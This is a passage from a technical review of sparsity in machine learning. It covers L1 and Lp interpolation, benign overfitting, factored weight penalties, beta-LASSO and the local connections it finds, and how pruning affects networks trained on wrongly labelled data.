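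Spreading weight over all the inputs also has a drawback, because it spreads the signal. With 400 examples and 20,000 inputs again, suppose that one input has a true coefficient of 1 and the rest have 0. Without noise, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the 400-dimensional space spanned by the training examples. On average that part contains only 400/20,000, or 2 per cent, of the vector's squared length, and the rest is lost.

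| Noise variance | Smallest L1 norm | Smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Noise adds 0.26 to the L1 error and only 0.02 to the L2 error. But the L2 solution is no better than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. Wang and colleagues simulated this case at a range of noise levels and also found that the L1 error rose with the noise, while the L2 error was high throughout.

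### Norms between L1 and L2

The Lp norm, (Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), gives L1 at p = 1 and L2 at p = 2, and values in between favour sparse solutions less strongly than L1 does. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, analysed these norms for normally distributed inputs, one relevant input and a fixed level of noise. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is the larger of

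d^(2p−2)/nᵖ and n/d.

The first term measures how much of the signal the solution loses, and it falls as p approaches 1. The second term comes from the noise and is unavoidable for any interpolator. Its constant factor grows as p approaches 1.

If d = n², the first term is n^(3p−4). The error then falls like n^(−0.7) at p = 1.1, and its rate approaches 1/n, nearly the best any method can achieve, as p gets closer to 1. For p = 4/3 and above, the error does not vanish. With the L1 norm itself, the error falls only like 1/ln n. The fast rates need large n, and the proof does not cover values of p extremely close to 1.

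The advantage also appeared in datasets of ordinary size. In 50 simulations with 100 examples and 5,000 inputs, L1 had the lowest error when there was no noise, and a norm between L1 and L2 had the lowest when the noise variance was 1. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the comparison with classifiers on leukaemia data, using 7,070 inputs and 65 training cases. L1 was best on the original labels, but a norm between L1 and L2 was best after they flipped some of the labels at random.

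They also tested a non-linear model, a kernel method that mimics very wide convolutional networks, on 500 handwritten digits. Test error rose steadily with depth when no label noise was added, but with added noise it was lowest at a medium depth. They interpret greater depth as a weaker preference for simple structure. That would make these results consistent with the linear ones, but depth also changes other things about the model, so the evidence is only suggestive.

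For noisy data in practice, Donhauser and colleagues advise using a penalty and accepting some training error rather than interpolating.

### Benign overfitting

The argument for sparsity is that surplus features let a model fit noise, but on a rival account, noise fitted with those features can do little harm to predictions. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, established when this happens for the linear model that fits the data exactly with the smallest L2 norm.

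Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along uncorrelated directions, and set aside the k strongest. The effective rank of the rest is

Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², summing over i > k.

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, Rₖ is simply their number. If one of them dominates, Rₖ is close to 1. Bartlett and colleagues choose k as the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. The error due to noise is then, within constant factors,

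σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ).

The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n examples. The term n/Rₖ is the error from fitting the noise. It is small when there are many more weak directions than examples, because a weight on a weak direction hardly changes any prediction and the noise is divided among many such weights in small amounts.

Suppose a problem has 1,000 examples, five strong inputs with variance 1 that determine the label, a million irrelevant inputs with variance one millionth each, and noise with variance 1. Chatterji and Long give the error of the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm as proportional to k/n + εp/n + n/p, where k is the number of strong inputs, n the number of examples, p the total number of inputs, and ε the variance of each weak input. The sum here is 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.007. The middle term is the signal lost to the weak inputs. As n grows,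 with p = n² and ε = 1/n², the error of this fit falls like 1/n. The error of the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm falls no faster than 1/(ln n)², even though only five inputs matter.

#### What happens when surplus inputs are removed

In this example, removing 99 per cent of the weak inputs without looking at the labels leaves 10,000, still enough to fit all 1,000 labels exactly. But the last term rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and the total error becomes about 15 times as large. Removing every weak input reduces the error to about 0.005, because the remaining five coefficients cannot fit 1,000 noisy labels exactly. Removing surplus features therefore helps if it goes far enough to prevent an exact fit. If it stops earlier, it removes directions that were absorbing the noise, so the noise affects predictions more.

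#### When overfitting is not benign

Overfitting does serious harm if there are too few surplus directions. When there are as many equally strong directions as examples, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance.

Surplus directions can also be too strong. The sum of all the variances must be small compared with n, or the weak directions absorb the signal along with the noise. This is why the L2 solution failed with 20,000 equally strong inputs.

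The two requirements conflict, since the variances must fall slowly enough to leave many similar directions but quickly enough to keep their sum small. For a fixed, infinite set of directions, very few rates of decay satisfy both. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances of the form k^(−α)(ln(k+1))^(−β), where k numbers the directions, and find that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Many more patterns of variance work when the number of directions is finite but far larger than n. Even if the original variances fall off exponentially, adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction can make overfitting benign.

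The true rule must also lie almost entirely in the strong directions. In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) split the solution into a part that estimates the signal and a part that only absorbs noise. Any signal in the second part is lost, so an input that matters but varies little gets no useful estimate. Their conditions cover every norm strictly between L1 and L∞ (the largest absolute weight) and do not require normally distributed inputs.

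*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves that, for normally distributed inputs with suitably unequal variances, the excess error of the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm vanishes. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, show that this can fail when the inputs are not normal. In their example, one input is +1 or −1 at random, a huge number of weaker inputs are +s or −s, and the labels are pure noise. For a suitable noise distribution, the L1 solution's error is, with probability at least one in five, at least σ² log n/9, a bound that grows with the amount of data.

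The failure occurs because there are so many weak inputs that every possible pattern of signs across the n examples very likely appears among them. Fitting the residuals from the strong input then takes weights with an L1 norm equal to the size of the largest residual divided by s. Minimizing the norm therefore means setting the strong input's weight to keep the largest residual small, so a few extreme noise values determine the result. With normally distributed inputs, the required norm depends on the typical size of the residuals, which is much more stable.

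The counterexample needs more than 2n·2ⁿ inputs for n training examples, which is over 40 million inputs for 20 examples. Wang and colleagues ran simulations in which each input was +1 or −1, with 400 training examples and far fewer inputs than the counterexample would need, and the error still followed σ²/ln(d/n). The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for L1, but it does not show that failures are common at realistic sizes.

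It is an open question how far benign overfitting explains deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models with a huge but finite number of features, and under reasonable assumptions the variances of those features fall slowly, as the theorem requires. But Bartlett and colleagues' proof also assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. These features are not, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

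## LASSO-style penalties in multi-layer networks

In a linear model, each input has one weight, so a penalty on the weights is also a penalty on the inputs. In a network with several layers, an input's effect on the output depends on the product of a chain of weights. A penalty on the separate weights amounts to a different penalty on that product.

### Penalties on products of weights

Suppose that a coefficient w is the product uv, with an L2 penalty of (u² + v²)/2 on the two factors. Many pairs of factors give the same product. For w = 4, the pair (4, 1) costs 8.5 and the pair (2, 2) costs 4. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

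(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |w|,

and the two sides are equal when the factors have the same size. Training can lower the penalty by evening out the factors, which leaves every prediction unchanged, so the cost of w settles at |w|. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product. Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, prove this for general training objectives, including those of neural networks. Every local minimum of the factored problem corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 problem, so factoring adds no new bad solutions, though it keeps any that the L1 problem already had.

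An L1 penalty on two successive weights a and b has a different effect. The least it can cost to produce a given product is

|a| + |b| ≥ 2√|ab|,

because (√|a| − √|b|)² cannot be negative. A product of 0.01 costs 0.2, a product of 1 costs 2, and a product of 4 costs 4. The cost rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so this penalty pushes small products to zero but shrinks large ones less than the LASSO does. That is attractive, since shrinkage caused most of the LASSO's error in the 1,000-coefficient example. The drawback is that the LASSO's penalty is convex and the square root is not, so training can get stuck in a poor local minimum even in linear regression.

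Both results follow the same pattern. When a weight w is the product of K factors with an L2 penalty on them, the smallest penalty that can produce w is proportional to |w| raised to the power 2/K. This gives the L1 penalty for two factors and the square root of |w| for four. In *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026) note that the same power appears in deep linear networks and in certain deep networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

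In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights a by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight b by the same number does not change the predictions. Ordinary weight decay can therefore balance the two layers, and the smallest penalty for each unit is |b| times the length of a. Summed over the units, this is an L1-type penalty that favours few hidden units. But each remaining unit can still use every input, and rotating the vector a does not change its length, so Ng's theorem on irrelevant inputs still applies.

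#### Why a penalty on weights is not a penalty on features

When an L1 penalty applies to both layers, the penalty on a prediction rule depends on how the network implements it. Take a linear rule that gives each of 100 inputs a weight of 0.01. If each input has its own hidden unit, the smallest possible penalty is 2√0.01 = 0.2 per path, or 20 in total. If all 100 inputs share one linear hidden unit, the smallest total is 2. The two networks make identical predictions from the same inputs, so the difference in penalty comes only from the wiring.

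Counting weights has the same weakness. A network with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 100,100 weights. Deleting all but one hidden unit leaves 1,001 weights, a sparsity of 99 per cent, but every input can still affect the output.

Removing an input means setting all its outgoing weights to zero. One way to encourage this is to multiply those weights, V, by a shared factor u and put an L2 penalty on both u and V. By the same argument as before, the smallest penalty for a given product uV is proportional to the length of that vector. Penalizing this length tends to keep or remove the whole group of weights. Ziyin and Wang use this form to select genes, with one shared factor for each gene.

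### How to get exact zeros

In principle, an L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent rarely does this, because the penalty's gradient stays the same size however small the weight is. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the penalty moves a weight by 0.001 towards zero at each step, so a weight of 0.0004 jumps to −0.0006, then back to 0.0004, and keeps alternating. When Ziyin and Wang ran gradient descent on a LASSO problem with a known solution, it never reached a sparse one at any step size they tried.

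The usual remedy is a proximal method, which takes each gradient step on the error alone and then soft-thresholds every weight, with the step size times λ as the threshold. This sets small weights to zero but also shrinks the rest. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 2023) undoes part of that shrinkage. Undoing all of it gives hard-thresholding.

Factoring each weight w into a product uv also avoids the jumps. Let g be the slope of the error with respect to w, and suppose u and v are already equal in size. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, both factors shrink by a constant proportion at each step as long as |g| is less than λ, which is also the condition for a zero coefficient in the LASSO. The factors approach zero smoothly, and a small cut-off then removes them. Ziyin and Wang suggest a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ for linear models and 10⁻³ for neural networks.

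A further option is to learn a mask, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues do by training a probability of keeping each weight.

#### What better optimisation achieves

Ziyin and Wang tested the factored penalty on six gene datasets, averaging about 300 samples, 40,000 inputs and ten classes. A network with an ordinary L1 penalty scored between 7 and 18 per cent. A combination of a linear model and a network, with one shared factor per gene, scored higher on all six, between 19 and 58 per cent. Ziyin and Wang conclude that gradient descent failed to find a sparse solution for the L1-penalised network and so could not prevent overfitting.

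The results are weaker evidence about networks than they seem, because the linear model with shared factors came within two percentage points of the combination on four of the six datasets and beat it on a fifth. The baselines also look suspiciously weak. A network with weight decay scored under 4 per cent on four datasets, well below the 10 per cent that guessing among ten equally common classes would give, so something other than memorisation may have gone wrong.

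On images, the factored penalty removed weights without raising accuracy. Ziyin and Wang trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It scored about 93 per cent with or without the penalty, and still scored above 90 per cent with only one weight in 500 remaining.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, use more factors to get a penalty closer to a count of non-zero weights. But with K equal factors y, so that w = yᴷ, the gradient contains yᴷ⁻¹ and almost vanishes near zero. In their example, the best value of y is 1 and training starts at −1. With an ordinary small step size, y never gets past zero. Adapting the step size to cancel the vanishing factor lets y cross zero and converge to 1. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method gave sparser networks than an L1 penalty at about the same accuracy.

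The main theorem assumes that the training objective is smooth and bounded and that the weights stay bounded. It shows that, after long enough training, each weight is either close to zero or close to a point where the error and the penalty balance. A weight at zero meets this condition automatically, whether the weight is unnecessary or training merely got stuck there. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the weights at zero are the ones that fitted noise.

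### Sparse solutions without a penalty

Factored weights can favour sparse solutions even when the training objective contains no penalty. The best-understood case is the diagonal linear network, a linear model in which each coefficient is a product, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, so that every input has its own path to the output. If this network starts from very small weights and trains until it fits the data exactly, it approaches the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. The product version that Warmuth and colleagues used against noise pixels applies the same factoring to a network's first layer.

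The preference comes from the way products grow. With no penalty, gradient descent changes u at a rate of −gv and v at a rate of −gu, so the sum u + v grows or decays exponentially, at a rate set by g. Suppose that a coefficient starts at a tiny size ε. It becomes noticeable by time t only if the average of g over training has exceeded, in absolute value,

ln(1/ε)/(2t).

In the LASSO, a coefficient likewise stays at zero until the slope of the error exceeds the penalty. Training time therefore acts as the inverse of a penalty, so stopping earlier is like using a stronger penalty.

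Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, makes this precise for squared error. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the average of the coefficients over training up to time t solves the LASSO problem with the penalty above. The result uses the average because the average slope of the squared error over training equals its slope at the average coefficients. The result is exact if each LASSO coefficient, divided by the penalty, changes in only one direction as the penalty falls. That condition held in 76 per cent of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs. Otherwise the match is approximate, though the LASSO objective stayed within 4 per cent of its minimum in the simulations Berthier plots.

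In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) calculate how small the starting weights must be for training to end near the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. They assume that training steps are infinitely small, that the network fits the data exactly, and that only one exact fit has the smallest L1 norm. With three or more layers, the distance from that solution shrinks in proportion to the initial scale α. With two layers, it shrinks like α^(1−ρ), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. In their simulations with noisy labels, ρ was very close to 1. At ρ = 0.9, the starting weights would have to be ten billion times smaller to reduce the distance tenfold.

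Matt and Stöger suggest that deeper networks may generalise better for this reason. With noisy labels, though, the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm does far worse than a well-tuned LASSO, so converging to it more closely need not improve predictions. Berthier's result suggests that early stopping is the more useful protection, because it leaves some of the noise unfitted.

The preference for sparsity also depends on keeping the factors close to zero. Karpel and colleagues study models that learn a series of tasks, where the usual L2 penalty pulls the weights towards their values from the previous task. If both factors of a coefficient were 1 after the first task, the penalty is then smallest when their product is 1, so it no longer favours zero. Karpel and colleagues restore the preference for zero with a specially weighted L2 penalty.

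All these proofs are about linear predictors. Berthier notes that nobody yet knows how to describe the corresponding preference in more complex networks. Even for products of full matrices, the obvious generalisation of the L1 result is wrong.

### β-LASSO and local connections

Convolutional networks are built so that each unit connects only to a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) tested whether an L1 penalty, which favors sparsity in general, could lead large fully connected image networks to learn local connections without having them built in.

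The method, β-LASSO, takes a gradient step that includes the L1 penalty and then deletes small weights:

θ ← θ − η(∇f(θ) + λ sign(θ))
θ ← 0 wherever |θ| < βλ

Here f is the training error, η is the step size and β sets how aggressively the algorithm deletes weights. Neyshabur used β = 50. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁵, values within the range of the experiments, the penalty moves a weight by 10⁻⁶ per step. The deletion threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times as large.

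A deleted weight returns if a single step moves it past the threshold, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights permanently. In this example, the step requires a gradient above 0.005. Neyshabur lowered the step size during training, so the required gradient kept rising, and the set of connections would have become harder to change towards the end.

The network had about 256 million weights in three layers. It trained for 4,000 passes through the data, with heavily altered copies of the images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

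| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no L1 penalty | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty, β = 0 | 82.45 | 55.58 | 93.80 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty, β = 1 | 82.52 | 55.96 | 93.66 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty, β = 50 | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |
| Locally connected, no L1 penalty | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
| Convolutional, no L1 penalty | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |

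These scores were the best for fully connected networks in 2020 but are now of historical interest. Neyshabur compared them to those of convolutional networks from around 2013. The comparison within the table is still useful, and it is reasonably fair because Neyshabur tried several strengths of weight decay for the networks without an L1 penalty.

More than half of the improvement on each dataset came with β = 0, which applies an L1 penalty but deletes no weights. Gradient descent with such a penalty leaves few weights at exactly zero, so much of the benefit must come from shrinking weights. Setting β = 50, which does delete weights, added 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.3 on SVHN.

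The penalty also changed what the first layer learned. Without it, each hidden unit drew on the whole image, although neighbouring pixels tended to have similar weights. With β-LASSO, most units kept connections only within a small region and often skipped pixels within it. Neyshabur's explanation is that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so a scattered sample covers a larger area with fewer weights. The first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network's and slightly more than the convolutional network's. The last layer stayed fairly dense.

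The algorithm does not use pixel positions, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the accuracy. The local pattern must therefore come from the data. Some of it may come from the altered copies, since shifting or rotating an image shows which pixels are neighbours.

Shakerinava and colleagues later found a smaller gain from β-LASSO when they trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes. The network scored 69.20 per cent without a penalty, 71.37 with β-LASSO and 73.66 with their own thresholding method, while the convolutional version scored 81.85. β-LASSO closed about a sixth of the gap to the convolutional version in their experiment, compared with more than three-quarters in Neyshabur's. The shorter training may explain some of the difference.

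Both sets of experiments used the datasets' ordinary labels. They show that an L1 penalty can improve predictions on new images, but they do not test whether it stops a network from fitting wrong labels.

### Few connections or the right ones

Neyshabur's comparison of architectures suggests that the number of weights matters less than their arrangement. The shallow networks had three layers and the deep ones had ten. None used an L1 penalty, and all trained for 4,000 passes over the training data.

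| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 89.79 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.07 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.62 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 87.05 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 85.86 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.63 |

The two locally connected networks are almost equally accurate, although one has 43 times as many weights as the other. The two fully connected networks have the same number of weights but differ in accuracy by 15 percentage points. In the shallow network, changing from full to local connections removes fewer than half the weights but closes most of the accuracy gap with the convolutional version.

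A penalty that removes no weights can help as much as one that removes nearly all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues also tried a penalty on the differences between weights, which pulls the weights towards shared values. On CIFAR-10, it scored 73.50 per cent with no weights at zero, almost the same as the 73.66 per cent their L1 method scored at 99.6 per cent sparsity. On handwritten digits shifted at random, it scored 95.04 per cent, compared with 93.57 for L1 and 92.40 without a penalty.

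#### What the theory counts

There is some theoretical support for keeping the number of non-zero weights low. Neyshabur proves a bound on generalisation error based on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. Each non-zero weight adds the bits for its value and position. The bound depends on the total number of available weights, n, only through log n, much as Ng's result for L1-penalised regression depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs.

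Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, bound the gap between training and test performance for deep networks. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound for a network with L layers, k non-zero weights and N training examples is

√(Lk/N).

Older bounds of this type use the total number of weights in place of k, so at 99 per cent sparsity the new bound is ten times smaller. A version for approximately sparse networks depends on the number of large weights, which are few, and the size of the many small ones. This version suits the β = 0 result, where weights shrank but few reached zero.

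The bound is still far too loose to guarantee anything for networks like Neyshabur's. With three layers, 256 million weights, 95 per cent sparsity and 50,000 images, the expression comes to about 28, while the gap it bounds cannot exceed 1. It is also the same for k local connections as for k scattered ones, so it cannot explain why local connections do better.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, show that which connections a network has can matter even when their number is fixed. They start from the fact that gradient descent with a given step size cannot settle in a solution where the error curves too sharply. Whether this rules out memorisation depends on which group of inputs each hidden unit receives.

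In one example, the three coordinates of a point on the surface of a sphere are spread over nine inputs, (z₁, 0, 0, z₂, 0, 0, z₃, 0, 0). Two networks each divide these inputs into three groups of three. The first groups neighbouring inputs, so each group contains one coordinate and two zeros. The second takes every third input, so one group contains all three coordinates and the others contain only zeros. In the first network, each group varies along a single line, and stability limits how closely the network can fit individual examples. In the second, the non-zero group varies as much as the original data, and that limit largely disappears.

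The restriction in the first network limits what it can learn. Its output is an average of the same function applied to each number separately, so it could not learn a label that depends on z₁ times z₂. The right connections therefore depend on the task as well as on the inputs.

Liang and colleagues prove that small groups of inputs give a useful guarantee when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The bound falls roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They also prove that for some datasets a sparse network can fit every label exactly and still be stable. This happens when a hidden unit can respond to a group of inputs from one training example and from no other example. They find that small patches of CIFAR-10 images are hard to isolate this way. The proofs cover only two-layer networks whose connections are fixed in advance, so they do not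 show that a penalty will find good connections.

#### When pruning finds the right connections

In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a fully connected network on 1.3 million small images in 1,000 classes. They repeatedly removed the smallest 30 per cent of the remaining weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. With 99 per cent of the weights gone, accuracy had risen from under 9 per cent to over 12 per cent, and the first-layer units with the most remaining connections were connected to pixels close to one another. This local pattern emerged without training on altered copies of the images.

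Sparsity alone did not produce this pattern. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) found no comparable local structure when they removed the same share of weights at random. They also found none when they pruned the smallest weights in networks trained on artificial images, which had the same averages and pairwise correlations as real images but no sharp edges. Conversely, *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) shows that fully connected networks can learn local connections without a sparsity penalty if the data have strong enough local structure of this kind.

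As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set, the gain from pruning shrank and finally vanished, and the surviving connections came to look like a random selection. They argue that with less data, chance variation in the weights becomes as large as the differences that mark useful connections, so a small weight no longer indicates a useless connection.

They also merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups, which were either meaningful, such as dogs or devices, or arbitrary. With meaningful groups, the network reached 36 per cent accuracy, pruning improved it, and local connections appeared. With arbitrary groups, accuracy was at most 13 per cent and the network mostly memorised its training images. Pruning did not improve accuracy, and the connections it kept again looked random. In these experiments, pruning found useful connections only when the network had already learned a real pattern.

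## How pruning changes what a network fits when labels are wrong

A network trained on data with some wrong labels can learn the real pattern and also memorise the wrong labels. Pruning protects against this only if it removes what the network memorised and keeps the pattern. The belief that pruning does this dates from when networks had a few thousand weights, and it rested on an argument about network size.

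### The claim that smaller networks overfit less

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla argued that for a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights generalises badly and one with too few cannot represent the data. They looked for the best trade-off between training error and complexity, measuring complexity by the number of non-zero parameters, which they admitted was an inexact measure.

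Their method deletes the weights whose removal should raise the training error least. At a minimum of the error the slope is zero, so setting a weight u to zero raises the error by about

hu²/2,

where h measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. Deleting a weight of 0.1 with h = 100 costs 0.5, while deleting a weight of 1 with h = 0.1 costs only 0.05. Pruning by weight size would delete the wrong one.

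This estimate treats each weight separately. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the other weights after each deletion. The cost of deleting weight w becomes

w²/(2[H⁻¹]),

where H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the error and [H⁻¹] is the diagonal entry of its inverse for that weight. Suppose that two weights each have a curvature of 1 and do nearly the same job, so that their cross term is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage puts the cost of deleting one of them at 0.5w². Optimal Brain Surgeon puts it at 0.095w², because a change in the other weight makes up for most of the loss.

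Hassibi and Stork hoped that pruning would eliminate the weights responsible for "learning the noise", and they wrote that networks would overfit without it. But both formulas measure the increase in training error from deleting a weight. A weight that fits a wrong label lowers the training error, so neither formula singles out such weights for deletion.

Early experiments gave modest support to the claim that pruning reduces overfitting. Le Cun and colleagues' network for reading handwritten digits had 2,578 parameters and about 9,300 training examples, so it was not overparameterised. With retraining, its training and test errors stayed almost the same until 60 per cent of the parameters had been deleted. This suggests that the deleted parameters were redundant, but it is not evidence that they had stored noise. Hassibi and Stork got a clearer gain when they cut NETtalk, a network that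 learns to pronounce written English, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell by 11 per cent. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues later found that Optimal Brain Surgeon, but not Optimal Brain Damage, could lower test error below the level reached by early stopping. They also warned that retraining a heavily pruned network can make it worse.

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) attributes a small gain in deep networks' accuracy to pruning, which it says reduced overfitting by finding the right capacity for the network. But retraining the pruned version of AlexNet, an image network, took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training, so either the extra training or the smaller number of weights could have improved its accuracy.

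### Pruning networks trained on wrong labels

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, set out to separate the two. Their main method, learning-rate rewinding, works as follows:

1. Train the network to completion.
2. Remove the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights.
3. Reset the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) to its value early in training, keep the surviving weights at their current values, and train again.
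4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

On CIFAR-10, the first round of training takes 160 passes through the data and each later round takes 150. After ten rounds of pruning, the network has trained for 1,660 passes, more than ten times as long as the dense model.

Jin and colleagues tested LeNet on handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They changed the labels of a random share of the training examples to other classes chosen at random. This share was 5, 10 or 15 per cent for MNIST, 15, 30 or 60 per cent for the CIFAR datasets, and 15 per cent for ImageNet, which makes 13 noisy benchmarks. Even at 60 per cent noise, 40 per cent of the trucks in CIFAR-10 are still labelled "truck", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on less than 7 per cent of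 them, so there is still a strong pattern to learn.

The best pruned network had a lower test error than the dense model on 11 of the 13 benchmarks and matched it on the other two. The gains were largest for VGG-16. Pruning lowered its test error by 5.2 percentage points with 15 per cent of the labels wrong, 16.1 points with 30 per cent wrong, and 34.6 points with 60 per cent wrong (the last figure is closer to 37 in most of the paper's tables).

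#### What the pruned network stops fitting

The training loss shows where these gains come from. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A network that had learned the true classes perfectly without memorising individual labels would give each wrong label a probability equal to its overall frequency. At 15 per cent noise, that probability is 0.15/9, or about 0.017, which gives a loss of 4.09. The table compares this ideal with the average losses that Jin and colleagues measured for VGG-16.

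| Share of labels wrong | Wrong labels: dense | Wrong labels: pruned | Wrong labels: ideal | Original labels: dense | Original labels: pruned | Original labels: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.06 | 3.28 | 4.09 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 2.99 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 2.55 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.92 |

The dense model fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. At 15 per cent noise, its loss on the wrong labels corresponds to a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for the pruned network and an ideal of 0.017. The gap in loss between wrong and original labels was 0.03 to 0.13 in the dense models and 1.38 to 2.97 in the pruned ones. Pruning therefore helped in the same way as a LASSO penalty does in linear regression, by leaving noise unfitted. The pruned networks also fitted the original labels less closely, but about half or more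 of that decline in fit is unavoidable, since a network that does not fit the wrong labels has to assign lower probabilities to the right ones.

Pruning has little to remove when the dense model has not memorised the wrong labels. The dense ResNet-50 had a loss of 7.53 on ImageNet's wrong labels, higher than the 6.91 it would get by giving all 1,000 classes equal probability. Pruning lowered this loss slightly, to 7.34, and improved test error by only about 0.3 points. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 falls between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It fitted the wrong labels much less closely than VGG-16 did, and at 30 per cent noise it gained 2.4 points from pruning.

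Mild pruning can increase memorisation. ResNet-20 fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the dense model did as long as it kept more than a tenth of its weights. Test error can also get worse before it improves as more weights are removed. When ResNet-20 kept fewer weights, its loss on the wrong labels rose well above its loss on the original ones. At extreme sparsity the two losses became similar again, because the network could no longer fit either kind of label.

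#### Difficult examples with right and wrong labels

Jin and colleagues also sorted the training examples into 20 groups by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label early in training. With two classes, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.14 from the label (1, 0) and 1.27 from the label (0, 1). The distance is therefore large for an easy picture with a wrong label, but also for an unusual picture with a correct label.

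On the ordinary datasets, the best pruned networks fitted every group of examples at least as well as the dense models did. The loss changed 3.5 to 71 times as much for the highest-scoring fifth of examples as for the rest. When many labels were wrong, the best pruned networks usually fitted the high-scoring examples worse than the dense models did. Jin and colleagues chose the sparsity by testing on held-out images, which favoured networks that fitted the difficult examples when labels were clean and networks that left many of them unfitted when labels were noisy. Leaving them unfitted can also reduce accuracy on rare but correctly labelled examples.

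Some of the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels are wrong or ambiguous. VGG-16 with 99 per cent of its weights removed fitted the training set worse than the dense model but predicted slightly better. Jin and colleagues then trained dense networks on 40 per cent of the data, including either the examples whose loss had risen most under pruning or the same number of random ones. Including the examples with the largest rises, rather than random ones, increased VGG-16's test error by up to 0.54 points, so some of the examples that the pruned network fitted less well were harmful.

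Jin and colleagues also found that the extra weights do little harm once the wrong labels are gone. They removed every training example that the best pruned network misclassified, then trained a dense network on the rest for the same number of steps. At 30 per cent noise, VGG-16's test error was 10.1 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for the pruned network and 31.5 per cent for the dense network trained on all the labels. At 60 per cent noise, the error was 17.8 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for the pruned network and 62.7 per cent for the dense network trained on all the labels. It may therefore be better to use a pruned network to find suspicious labels, then train a dense one on the remaining examples to make predictions.

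### Longer training and smaller networks

Jin and colleagues ran one control with the extra training but no pruning, and another with fewer weights but no extra training. They also varied the pruning method. The table gives test error in per cent for the two CIFAR-10 networks.

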